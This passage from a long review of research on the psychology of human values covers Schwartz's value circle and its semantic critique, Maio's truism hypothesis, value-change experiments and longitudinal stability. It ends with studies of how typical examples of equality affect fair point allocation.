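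Leszkowicz and colleagues also cite two genetic studies, by Knafo and Spinath and by Schermer and colleagues, in support of the circle. Genetic findings would be evidence for its structure if the same inherited differences led people to rate neighbouring values higher and opposite values lower. Finding that genes affect how much people care about tradition would not be enough, because that could be true however values were arranged.

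### Maps made from meaning

If the semantic objection is right, people should be able to produce the circle without saying what matters to them. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge what values mean. They used seven tasks and, for most of the tasks, turned the answers into maps with multidimensional scaling. They laid each map over an idealised version of Schwartz's circle, rotating, flipping and resizing it to get the closest match. The fit score is read like a correlation, with 1 as a perfect match.

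| Task | People | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values, in pairs | 109 | .86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten broad values, with definitions | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | .89 and .92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten broad ones | 156 | .80 |
| Compare 57 values with the four higher-order values | 107 | .68 |
| Place 57 values along Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | .73 and .72 |
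| Sort 57 values into piles | 129 | .49 |
| Arrange 57 values on a screen | 152 | .71 |

The idealised map put all the values in each higher-order group in the same place. The fits therefore show how well people's judgments reproduced Schwartz's four groups, but they provide little evidence about the order of the ten values within those groups.

People's sorting of values fit the circle best when Coelho and colleagues supplied Schwartz's ten categories and worst when people made their own piles. Those piles showed one broad division, between values that concern other people (self-transcendence and conservation) and values that concern oneself (self-enhancement and openness). They didn't clearly separate caring for others from obeying them. This may be partly because some people make only a few large piles, which hides finer distinctions.

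The screen task also tested whether the circle appears within individuals. Each person dragged the 57 values around until similar ones were close together, and 90 of the 152 people (59 per cent) produced a map that matched Schwartz's better than chance. More educated people tended to match it better (r = .28), possibly because they understood the words better. Coelho and colleagues note that earlier studies of importance ratings, by Gollan and Witte and by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, had also found the circle within individuals. The circle therefore doesn't appear only when researchers pool many people's answers, though a sizeable minority don't show it. Coelho's doctoral thesis, *Which values are similar?* (2018), reports four further studies in which people judged behaviours that express values, and these behaviours fell into broadly the same arrangement.

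The same 152 people also rated how important each value was to them, and the map from those ratings matched the map from their similarity judgments at .74. Coelho and colleagues take this as a sign of deep connections between what values mean and what motivates people. But the match also supports the semantic objection, because people could have produced the circle in their ratings by following the meanings of the words. Two very different maps would have ruled that out.

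Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, took the objection further by testing the questionnaire's wording without respondents. They used language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to turn each of the 57 portraits in Schwartz's 19-value questionnaire into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the best model, the similarities between the 19 values correlated .74 with the correlations between those values in human answers from 49 countries, accounting for 55 per cent of their variation. Scaling again produced a roughly circular map.

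Pellert and colleagues got negative correlations only after subtracting the average embedding from every portrait. This is the same arithmetic as centring a person's ratings, so it can explain the negative correlations but not the circular arrangement. The models may also have learned from the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory, since both are online. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much because they never told the models what they were looking for, but a model could have learned which values belong together from articles about the theory.

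The circle of values found in text may itself have come from human motives. People write about ambition damaging friendships partly because they have seen it happen. Meaning and motive are also hard to separate because part of knowing what "ambitious" means is knowing what ambitious people want.

The semantic objection is therefore strong against the claim that a circle in the ratings is enough to reveal conflicting motives, but weaker as an account of how people fill in the survey. If people worked out most of their ratings from the meanings of the words, each person should rate values they consider closely related very similarly. In Pakizeh and colleagues' third experiment, the correlation between how related two values seemed and how far apart the student had rated them was only −.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. The four-point scales probably reduced that figure,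 but people could still be drawing on much besides the meanings of the words.

A more decisive test would study people who are motivated by values with dissimilar meanings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that family doctors need to value both achievement and benevolence to succeed, although the two are on opposite sides of the circle. If doctors' importance ratings placed these values close together but their similarity judgments placed them far apart, the ratings would reflect what doctors want and not just what the words mean.

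## What supports a single value in the mind?

The circle describes how values relate to one another, but not what makes a person hold any one of them. If someone asks the woman on the hiring panel why equality matters, she might argue that nobody chooses their parents. She might have no argument ready but feel angry at the thought of an unfair shortlist. Or she might remember standing up for a colleague and conclude that equality must matter to her. Psychologists call these cognitive, affective and behavioural support, and a value could depend on any mixture of them.

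### Beliefs nobody argues about

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. One was that people should brush their teeth every day. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the Opinion Science podcast, Maio recalls that McGuire's participants agreed strongly with such statements but often couldn't justify them, and that a paragraph or two of counter-argument could quickly change their minds. They had never needed to work out a defence because they had never heard anyone attack these beliefs.

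In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are truisms. Frost counts a statement as a truism if people agree with it strongly but lack reasons for it. Values easily meet the first criterion. Frost also mentions Rokeach's observation that adults teach values in an all-or-nothing way. Adults don't tell a child to be a little bit honest, for example, so the child gets little practice in working out the reasons for honesty.

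The second criterion is harder to check. When Maio asked people why helpfulness was important, some said they had never thought about it. Others said that God says we should help or that their family had taught them to. Some suggested that others might help them in return, but then got confused about who would have to help first. Maio wanted to know more, such as why their families thought helpfulness was important. But for a believer, God's command is a good reason, so whether people lack reasons depends partly on what the researcher accepts as a reason.

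### Asking people why

Maio and Olson's main test does not require judging the answers. It uses a method from the psychologist Timothy Wilson's research on attitudes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that thinking about the reasons for a feeling can disrupt it, because people often struggle to work out why they feel as they do. *Effects of Introspecting About Reasons* (Wilson, 1995) proposes that thinking about reasons makes people focus on whatever thoughts come easily to mind at the time, and that they infer their attitude from those thoughts.

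Suppose the woman on the panel rates equality 7 out of 7 because she feels strongly about it. When asked why, she says that staff complain less in a fair workplace and that fair employers have a better reputation. These reasons would justify a 5 at most, so if she relies on them, her rating will fall. Someone who had argued about equality for years would remember arguments that justified a 7 and have no reason to change it. A third person, who starts at 4 and thinks of a good argument, might go up. The hypothesis therefore predicts that ratings will change, but not always downwards.

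In Maio and Olson's first experiment, analysing the reasons for particular values changed how people rated those values. In the second, some participants were given supporting reasons beforehand, and only those who had not received any changed their ratings. In the third, the effect appeared across a range of individual differences.

The second experiment matters most, as it suggests that people in the first changed their ratings because they had no reasons to hand. The first experiment alone could mean that people change any rating they have to think hard about, perhaps because they start to doubt themselves or want to seem thoughtful. But that should also have affected the people who had been reading supporting reasons, and their ratings didn't change.

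The experiments show that people's reasons don't come to mind readily enough to keep a rating steady, but people may still have them. Someone who knew good arguments for equality at 18, but has hardly thought of them since, might react just like someone who never knew any, and reading a list of reasons would help both of them. The experiments also don't show that values are unusual in this respect, since Wilson had already found that analysing reasons can change attitudes.

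The second rating might also be the more accurate one. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to reflect on themselves gave self-ratings that matched their friends' ratings of them, although the benefits depended on the kind and length of reflection. In Maio and Olson's third experiment, ratings that people made after analysing their reasons predicted their relevant attitudes less well than their earlier ratings did, but only among high self-monitors, people who adjust their behaviour to suit the company they are in. For everyone else, the analysis changed the ratings but did not make them noticeably worse predictors.

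Frost cites another article by Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) as evidence that the hypothesis holds for both personal values, such as inner harmony, and societal values, such as a world at peace. The result for societal values is a little surprising, because people hear far more public argument about peace than about inner harmony and might have picked up some reasons for valuing peace.

### Attacking equality and defending it

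People who lack reasons for a value should find it hard to defend. In the early 2000s Maio wrote a couple of pages attacking equality, with examples about hiring and quotas, and compared people who had read them with people who hadn't. Speaking from memory, he told Opinion Science that the readers' ratings moved by something like 30 to 50 per cent. He had expected people to hold on to equality even if they couldn't answer the arguments.

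The examples about quotas may have lowered the ratings by changing what readers took "equality" to mean. A reader who usually thinks of equality as equal pay might, after two pages on quotas, take the word to mean quotas and rate it lower, while still caring about equal pay as much as before. The change may also have been brief, since Maio says there were no follow-ups. Bardi and Goodwin trace values to a person's needs, temperament, culture, upbringing and experiences, and a two-page essay alters none of these. The lower ratings are therefore better evidence that people defend equality poorly on the spot than that they would easily give it up.

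McGuire had also studied how to protect truisms. Most researchers at the time studied what makes a message persuasive, while McGuire asked how people could resist one (Fransen, 2023). He proposed inoculation, which prepares people for an attack by having them practise a defence first.

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, tested whether preparing a defence of equality makes people harder to persuade against it. In their first experiment, some participants came up with support for equality and others rebutted arguments against it. A later attack persuaded both groups less than it persuaded people who had prepared no defence. The second experiment compared producing rebuttals with reading reasons for and against equality. Each task gave some protection, and people who did both resisted the attack most.

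Preparing a defence led people to argue back more against the attack. Those who argued back more rated equality as more important afterwards and had more favourable attitudes on related issues. The experimenters controlled who prepared a defence, but not how much people argued back, so some may have argued more because they still cared more about equality. That doesn't affect the main finding that preparation helps. But practice might help people defend almost any belief, including ones they already have plenty of reasons for. The truism hypothesis implies that practice should help less with those beliefs, and a comparison with a familiar controversy would test this.

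In an experiment by Blankenship and colleagues (2012), which Hanel and colleagues describe, an attack on equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. One would expect this if people are used to defending their opinions on a disputed policy but have never had to defend the value behind it. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that reasons for a value can also lead people to act more in line with it.

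### Could values be intuitions that need no reasons?

People might give poor reasons for their values because the values never depended on reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found a similar pattern in moral judgments, which he called moral dumbfounding. He described acts that disgust people, such as having sex with a dead chicken, and removed the practical objections one by one. People kept objecting even when they couldn't say why.

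This would explain the answers about helpfulness just as well as the truism hypothesis does, but the two explanations predict different responses to attack. An intuition that doesn't depend on reasons should survive when the reasons fail, as disgust did in Haidt's research. Ratings of equality, however, fell under attack, and preparing arguments protected them. So the evidence favours the truism hypothesis, at least for equality.

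The comparison isn't exact, because Haidt rebutted people's reasons for condemning something, whereas the essay gave people new reasons to think less of equality. Someone might keep their view in the first case but not the second. Maio says nobody has yet tried the equivalent of dumbfounding with values. That would mean rebutting each of a person's reasons for equality in turn and seeing whether they still felt good about it.

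People can have reasons for a view without the view depending on them. Abelson (1986) describes a survey in which most strong supporters of capital punishment said their fundamental reason was that it deterred crime. When asked whether they would still support it if they saw completely clear evidence that it didn't, over 90 per cent said yes. People may be wrong about how they would react to such evidence, but if they are right, deterrence was a justification they had added to a view they held anyway. Someone's belief in equality could likewise be independent of all the arguments they have for it.

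Values may also be the point at which people have no further reasons to give. Someone who wants equal pay can explain that it makes people more equal, but someone who wants equality for its own sake has no further aim to cite. Maio calls values "the backstops for arguments", and Frost allows that people may not build up reasons for values partly because values are so fundamental. On this view, a lack of reasons wouldn't mean that people had neglected to think about their values. This is a fair point about what justifies a value, but if it also fully explained the psychology, spending an hour on arguments for equality shouldn't make anyone hold that value more firmly. Bernard and colleagues found, however, that preparing arguments did help.

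### Feelings and remembered conduct

According to Frost, Maio and Olson suggested that values get their importance from strong feelings and from people's memories of acting on those values.

Some direct evidence suggests that feelings support values. Maio and his colleagues asked people to list reasons for their values and to rate the feelings they associated with those values. The feelings were closely related to how important people said the values were, and the reasons were much less so. But the methods alone could make feelings look like the better predictor, because rating how one feels about equality is very similar to rating its importance, whereas listing reasons is a different task and researchers have to turn the lists into numbers. Maio concedes that the two measures are not fully comparable and that researchers have mostly taken the emotional basis of values for granted.

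If equality depends mainly on feeling, it should also hold up when people don't think much. VanBerkel concluded from three studies that low-effort thinking may favour values to do with hierarchy at the expense of egalitarian ones. However, in one of the studies, people who evaluated values superficially rated hierarchy higher but did not rate equality lower. In another, a task meant to use up people's capacity for mental effort didn't significantly change their ratings. People therefore don't seem to need much thought to keep valuing equality, though the results are too mixed to show what sustains it.

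The evidence that people's memories of their own behaviour support their values is less direct. In a Cardiff doctoral thesis, *Social Values and Self-Regulation*, Rees (2006) had 39 students rank 20 values and rate how far they possessed each one. The two measures correlated at about .5. Students who care about being helpful may remember helping people, but they may also overrate how helpful they are.

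Rees also found that people have more reasons for some values than for others. The students explained why they considered their three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked values important or unimportant. They gave an average of 16.4 reasons for the top three and 13.8 for the bottom three, and were quicker with the top three (66 seconds against 79). That is between four and six reasons per value, so the students did not lack reasons entirely. They may have made up many of them on the spot, but the difference in speed suggests that they had thought more about the values they ranked highest. Rees concludes that many of the values central to a person's identity have both reasons and feelings behind them, while peripheral values have only feelings. If so, the truism hypothesis best fits values that a person approves of but hasn't built much of their life around.

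### Ideals and oughts

The feelings attached to a value also differ in kind. The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished the person someone would ideally be from the person they think they ought to be. In his theory, falling short of the ideal makes people dejected (sad or discouraged), while falling short of who they think they ought to be makes them agitated (tense or uneasy).

Rees expected people's most central values to work mainly as ideals (values they would like to have) and their peripheral ones as oughts (values they think they should have), and measured centrality by rank. In a second study, 48 students rated each value from 0 to 3 as an ideal and as an ought. Their three highest-ranked values together scored 8.23 out of 9 as ideals and 7.81 as oughts, while their three lowest-ranked scored 4.33 and 4.7. The first study found the same pattern, so it is probably real, but the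 differences are small, and people mostly want to have the values they think they should have.

The students also reported their emotions over the previous week. Those who fell further short of their ideals on their top values reported more dejection (r = .26) but hardly any more agitation (r = .05), which fits Higgins's theory. However, dejection also correlated with falling short of what they thought they should be on the same values (r = .18), and a sample of 48 is too small to distinguish the two correlations with dejection.

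Experiments give better evidence of cause. Rees had 60 students write an essay arguing against either their top value or drinking coffee. Those who attacked their value felt more dejected afterwards (3.28 versus 2.29 on a scale that runs to 12) but not more agitated. Attacking any value might be more depressing than attacking a drink, so in the next study 53 students argued against either their top value or the one they had ranked tenth. Attacking the top value again caused more dejection (3.46 versus 1.66), so the value's rank probably matters.

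The evidence on agitation is weaker. Among students who expected readers, those who attacked their tenth-ranked value were more agitated than those who attacked their top one (5.17 against 3.00). Among students who wrote in private, there was no reliable difference. Rees concludes that betraying a peripheral value upsets people only when others might find out. But the direct test of whether an audience mattered more for peripheral values than for central ones was not significant (F(1, 48) = 1.47), and each of the four groups had only about 13 people.

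A value's content seems to matter as well as its rank. In later studies in the thesis, openness values such as freedom were more likely to be ideals than oughts, and people who felt they had fallen short of them reported more dejection. Self-discipline might instead be an ought, something people think they should have but don't much want.

"Should" can also refer to different standards. A person may feel a personal duty to be obedient, or may only know that other people expect it. *What Kinds of Value Motives*, a study of 1,456 people in eight countries, had people rate separately what they personally valued and what they thought their society expected them to value. Rees's question of how far students should possess a value covers both standards, though only the expectations of others would obviously make an audience matter. In Maio's own data, the two kinds of rating, ideal and ought, correspond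 closely, with ideals tending to dominate in the West.

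## What happens to other values when one changes?

An essay against equality can make people rate equality as less important. If Schwartz's circle describes motives, these people should also care less about social justice, which serves the same motive, and more about wealth and authority, which serve an opposing one. Politeness and curiosity are roughly a quarter of the way round the circle from equality, so their importance should hardly change. This is a harder test of the circle than the maps, which rest on correlations across people.

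### Rokeach's self-confrontation procedure

In the late 1960s Rokeach developed a way of changing values that psychologists call self-confrontation. He wanted to make people aware of a contradiction in their own values and attitudes that they had never noticed. He contrasted this with two usual methods, getting people to act against their beliefs and showing them that others disagree.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the version that Rokeach used with students at Michigan State University. The students ranked 18 values and guessed how their fellow students had ranked them on average. The experimenter then showed them the real average, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and told them that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. After stating their position on the civil rights movement,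 the students saw a second table, which showed that students on all sides ranked freedom highly, but that opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low and activists ranked it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to the freedom of others. The students then compared their own rankings with both tables and said which of their rankings they were satisfied with.

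In Rokeach's theory, a student who thinks of himself as fair-minded feels dissatisfied with himself when he sees that he has ranked equality near the bottom of his values. He then ranks equality higher because that is easier than giving up his view of himself.

Freedom and equality generally rose in the students' rankings, and Rokeach still found increases 15 to 17 months later. A control group that only ranked the values showed no similar change. The students who went through the procedure also developed more egalitarian racial attitudes and were more likely to do things such as join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Imitation could explain the rise in freedom, which was first in the average ranking. It doesn't easily explain the result for equality, which was eleventh, because copying the average would have lowered equality for anyone who started with it higher.

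In an experiment with 300 students, McLellan left out one part of the procedure at a time to test which parts matter. Four weeks later, neither value had changed significantly among students who hadn't seen their peers' rankings, or among those who hadn't heard the experimenter's interpretation. Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, also found that seeing a group's rankings was not enough. But in his experiment, only the students he confronted with an inconsistency without using any outside information raised equality significantly more than the control group did, which conflicts with McLellan's finding that the peers' rankings are necessary. A close copy of Rokeach's original procedure also failed to raise equality significantly in Paris's experiment, so it is unclear how reliable the method is.

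Researchers have used self-confrontation with other values too. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) first found that people who succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, unlike those who failed. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment, and the self-confrontation group lost the most weight.

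### Invented rankings and new values

Rokeach expected a change in one value to affect others, but had no model to predict which ones. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, used Schwartz's circle to make that prediction. In the first of their five experiments (the others primed values), 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order group. Most of them then saw what they believed was the average ranking of Cardiff students. The researchers had invented versions of this ranking, each with a different group of values in the top four places, and randomly assigned students to them.

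In one version, the top four values were loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. Students picked out these values, compared them with their own top four, and read that people who hold them care about everyone's welfare, including that of people who live differently. They then explained in their own words why Cardiff students prized these values. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory.

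Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values. Forgiving, honest, social justice and broad-minded now represented self-transcendence, and authority, capable, influential and wealth represented self-enhancement. The students had seen no peer rankings of these values, so they had nothing to copy directly. After excluding nine students who had become suspicious, Maio and colleagues calculated how many places each group of values had moved on average. A plus sign means the values moved up.

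| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

Some values had to fall, because a value can move up a ranking only if another moves down. Self-transcendence values rose by an average of 2.34 places, so the other three groups had to lose 2.34 places between them. (Each row should therefore add up to zero. Some don't quite, perhaps because a few students skipped or repeated a rank.) An equal split would have been 0.78 places each, but self-enhancement values fell by 2.60 places, while openness and conservation values barely moved. In the other three conditions, too, the opposing values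 fell significantly compared with the control group, and the two unrelated groups of values did not change significantly.

Because participants ranked their values, a fall in one value's rank may not mean they cared about it less. Suppose a student would rate wealth 4 out of 7 both before and after reading about her peers. If her ratings of honesty and social justice rise and overtake wealth, it will drop in her ranking even though she cares about it as much as before. Maio and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment with ratings, which can all rise together, would strengthen their case.

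### Were the students just agreeing with their peers?

The students could have raised their ratings of the promoted values because they wanted to fit in. They had just read a description of what Cardiff students supposedly cared about, and they could easily have worked out that people who prize equality and helpfulness probably also prize social justice and forgiveness.

Conformity explains less well which values fell. The invented rankings put opposing values at an average of 10.5 and unrelated ones at 10 or 11, so a student who only followed them had no reason to demote wealth and authority more than creativity or obedience. But she could have assumed that people who care about everyone's welfare don't care much about wealth, and so used the circle to guess what her peers were like without feeling any conflict between her own motives. This explanation is close to the semantic objection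 to the questionnaires, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Paris's and McLellan's results are some evidence against conformity as the explanation, since peer rankings alone changed little in their studies. But McLellan waited four weeks before measuring values again, whereas the Cardiff students ranked the new values in the same session, when any wish to agree with their peers would have been strongest. Maio and colleagues call the procedure heavy-handed and did not follow the students up. Rokeach followed people for longer, but the lasting changes he found were in freedom and equality, the values he had targeted. We therefore don't know whether the falls in opposing values would have lasted even a week.

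### What makes a change last?

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin (2011) argue that a single event usually changes values only temporarily. They describe an automatic and an effortful route to change. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings bring a value to mind and strengthen its links in memory without the person noticing. In their example, someone who has just moved to a more individualistic country gets a spa invitation from a flatmate, and hearing it in the local language makes her think of pleasure before cost. On the effortful route, something makes a person question a value's importance, and they may change their mind or resist.

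On either route, the old values usually return, because they have more links to the rest of what the person thinks. A change generally lasts only if the cue or challenge recurs, though one occasion can be enough if it makes the person think hard about how the value applies to different parts of life. Self-confrontation seems to use both routes. It makes people think about their values, but Bardi and Goodwin note that the amount of change didn't depend on whether people thought the information was valid or accepted the interpretation of their own values.

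Some changes after dramatic events have been brief, as this account predicts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish pupils and students rated security higher than similar groups had before. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, note that security later returned to its earlier level. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study of Polish adults during the first lockdown. Security and concern for others had risen by the second week, but these increases had shrunk by the fourth. Humility and obedience to rules were still higher then.

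Lasting circumstances should affect values more than temporary ones. Bardi and Goodwin cite a study by Kohn and Schooler in which employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. People generally adapt by caring more about values they can pursue and less about those they can't. Security is an exception, because people who lack it tend to want it more.

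Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* and measured change with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. War and terrorism had the largest effect, on conservation values (g = 0.94), followed by regional economic events (0.79), but these figures come from only three and two samples, respectively. Emigration had effects of only about 0.2 on conservation, openness and self-enhancement. The passage of time alone had effects of 0.28 to 0.46, so it is hard to attribute much change to emigration itself.

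These averages are difficult to interpret. Pop and David predicted that values would change but not in which direction, and they report positive averages for all four higher-order groups, including opposing ones. The figures therefore seem to show how much values changed rather than how much more important they became. If so, random ups and downs would add to the averages instead of cancelling out. The studies also differed so much that Pop and David advise against reading their overall average as a single effect.

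In the European survey data that *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* analyses, people born abroad rated conservation and self-enhancement higher than natives did. They may have held those priorities before they moved, so comparing them with natives doesn't show how much moving changed their values.

### Following the same people

Bardi and colleagues measured the same people twice to find out whether values change together outside the laboratory. They studied 811 teenagers over nine months, one group of British first-year students over three months and another over a year, and 135 Australian adults over two years. They subtracted each person's first score for a value from the second and mapped which changes went together. In all four groups the map broadly resembled Schwartz's circle, with one or two values out of place. The largest exception was in the three-month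 student group, where students who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (r = −.26), although the two values are neighbours on the circle.

Three of the studies used centred scores, but centring alone can't produce a circle. Passing moods are a more serious concern, because a teenager who felt generous on the second day might have given higher ratings to everything about helping others. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that two measurements aren't enough to distinguish such fluctuations from lasting change.

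Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, measured the values of 465 high-school students four times over three years, so a single unusual day matters less. The students' trends in the 19 values again followed the circle. But on average, the desire to dominate others and concern for nature both rose, even though they belong to opposing groups. This can happen if some students come to care more about power while others come to care more about protecting nature. Average changes are therefore a poor test of the circle, which concerns conflicts within a person.

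If conflicting priorities are uncomfortable, people whose values fit Schwartz's circle badly should change the most. da Costa, Sneddon and colleagues (2025), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, found this in 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures. Careless answers could produce the same result, since someone who answers at random will seem to have incoherent values the first time and different values the next. The link between incoherence and change was stronger when the researchers compared each child with the typical pattern in their own sample instead of Schwartz's ideal pattern, so fitting in with peers may matter as well as inner conflict.

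### How stable are values over the years?

Researchers usually measure the stability of values by correlating people's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 would mean that those who valued security more than others at the start still did so by the same margin at the end. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites average correlations of .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) reports an average of .44 between the first and last surveys of 1,599 Dutch people followed for 12 years.

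Values measured 12 years apart correlated at about .44, but much of this apparent instability is probably measurement error. The average correlation between consecutive surveys was only about .53, and it was almost the same whether they were one year or three years apart. If values were changing quickly, the longer gaps should have produced clearly lower correlations. If all of the one-year instability were error, the true correlation over 12 years would be about .44 / .53, or .83.

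Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's own ordering of nine values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged .61, with .64 for baby boomers and .48 for millennials, the youngest generation in the study. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's descriptions of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own, so the stability doesn't come only from people repeating a familiar description of themselves.

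Among the Australian adults, older people's values changed only slightly less than younger people's (r = −.15). Those who had been through more upheaval, such as bereavement, changed their values more (r = .25). Leijen and colleagues found that most change occurred among millennials, who came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security, self-direction and the welfare of others. But their study included only people who had answered every survey, who may be unusually public-spirited. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch panel, including many who had missed surveys, and found that values kept changing into late adulthood.

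*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed German surveys of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years and 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. However, the general survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy partnership and children. People in their twenties and thirties might care more about these because they are starting families, without becoming more attached to tradition. The activists instead rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and conservation rose among them too.

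## How is an abstract value applied to a concrete case?

A person can give equality the same high rating at 30 and at 50, yet apply it in one case and overlook it in the next. Equality can mean that everyone ends up with the same amount, or that people who need more or contribute more get more. Other values are also open to interpretation. Some people invoke the sanctity of life against abortion but not against capital punishment, and others do the reverse. Psychologists at Cardiff University point out that English speakers use the word "free" in free speech, free enterprise and free love, which serve very different motives.

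Maio and his colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether it matters which example of equality someone thought about last. It shouldn't matter if values guide people in the same way across situations, as most research had assumed.

### Dividing points between two teams

They measured equal treatment with a task adapted from one that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel published in 1970. Each participant draws a slip of paper that puts them in a red or a blue team. Random assignment to a meaningless group is enough to make people favour it, which Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) call the minimal group effect. The participant then divides points between future members of the two teams by choosing one column on each of six pages. One page offers these choices:

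| Team | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| Blue | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A red player who chooses the first column gives both people 16 points. Each step to the right moves one point from blue to red, until red gets 28 and blue gets 4, a difference of 24. On another page the choices run from 4 for red and 28 for blue up to 16 each, so the best a red player can do for her own team is an equal split. Her favouritism score is the total she gives her own team across all pages minus the total she gives the other team. A score of 0 means both teams received the same total, and 72 is the maximum. Using totals makes sense because some participants said they had favoured one team on one page and made up for it on another.

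Maio and colleagues also gave participants a selfish reason to discriminate. Participants expected to play a quiz afterwards, starting with the average number of points their team's members had awarded to their own side. A high score can therefore reflect self-interest as well as loyalty. Nor does it necessarily show a failure to live up to equality, since someone could reasonably think that players in a game are allowed to try to win. But when the researchers asked participants in one experiment to explain their choices, about half mentioned fairness, so many of them thought equality was relevant.

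### Is it the reasons or the examples?

In 2001, Maio and colleagues found that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality divided points more equally than people who had only had the value brought to mind. In a second experiment, people who had thought about their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful afterwards than people who had rated their positive feelings about it.

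This is to be expected if values are truisms. However, listing reasons did not make equality more important to people or easier to bring to mind. The content of the reasons seemed to matter more. People whose reasons included concrete cases, such as affirmative action at work, shared the points more equally than people whose reasons did not. But people chose their own reasons, and those who mentioned concrete cases may already have thought the most about discrimination. To find out whether the cases make a difference, researchers have to assign people the cases to think about.

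For a 2009 study, Maio and colleagues needed two cases to which equality applies equally well, only one of which is a typical example. They asked 12 people to list situations in which equality matters. Ten mentioned work and hiring, so the researchers set both cases in hiring. Another 20 students rated sex discrimination as a more typical kind of discrimination than discrimination against left-handers, but almost all of them considered both unacceptable.

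In the first experiment, some students spent seven minutes listing reasons why equality matters when a company chooses between a man and a woman for a senior post. Others did the same for a choice between a right-handed and a left-handed candidate. A control group listed reasons for liking their favourite coffee-shop drink. Everyone then rated the importance of equality, so they all had the value in mind when they began what they believed was a separate study about a quiz.

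The students who had thought about women had an average favouritism score of 34.27, compared with 53.57 for those who had thought about left-handers and 54.87 for the control group. Reasons for treating left-handers equally had no more effect than reasons for liking a drink, so reasons for equality are probably not enough by themselves to change how people behave. The three groups rated equality about equally important (5.83, 5.57 and 5.50 on the scale from −1 to 7).

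Frost, whose thesis includes this experiment, noticed that the two cases had prompted different kinds of reasons. For women, students tended to restate the principle, for instance by writing that being male or female shouldn't matter. For left-handers, they tended to mention consequences, such as breaking the law or making employees less productive. Perhaps thinking about consequences leads students to calculate their own advantage. To test this, Frost gave 90 sixth-form pupils ready-made reasons of either kind, paired with either case. He reports that the typical case again led to more equal allocations.

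The next two experiments left out the reasons, and participants only read a short story about job interviews. In one version, the interviews took place in a café with a cobbled floor, which made it hard for women in heels to walk around while giving their presentations. In another, the position of the lectern put left-handed candidates at a disadvantage. In the third experiment, interviewers who were anxious not to seem prejudiced unsettled either a Black applicant or an applicant with an eye patch. The control groups read no story and only answered questions about equality.

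| Experiment | People | Typical case | Atypical case | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Women: 34.27 | Left-handers: 53.57 | 54.87 |
| 2 | 60 | Women: 13.36 | Left-handers: 30.35 | 43.44 |
| 3 | 60 | Black applicant: 27.00 | Applicant with eye patch: 51.85 | 53.20 |
| 4 | 77 | Black applicant: 22.55 | Left-handed applicant: 35.57 | None |

The averages describe individual students poorly. In the first experiment, the scores of those who had thought about women had a standard deviation of 30.39. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 36, which would occur only if everyone scored either 0 or 72. Many students must therefore have scored near an extreme. Thinking about the typical case probably led some students to switch from heavily favouring their own team to sharing equally, rather than making everyone slightly fairer.

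### Three routes from one case to the next

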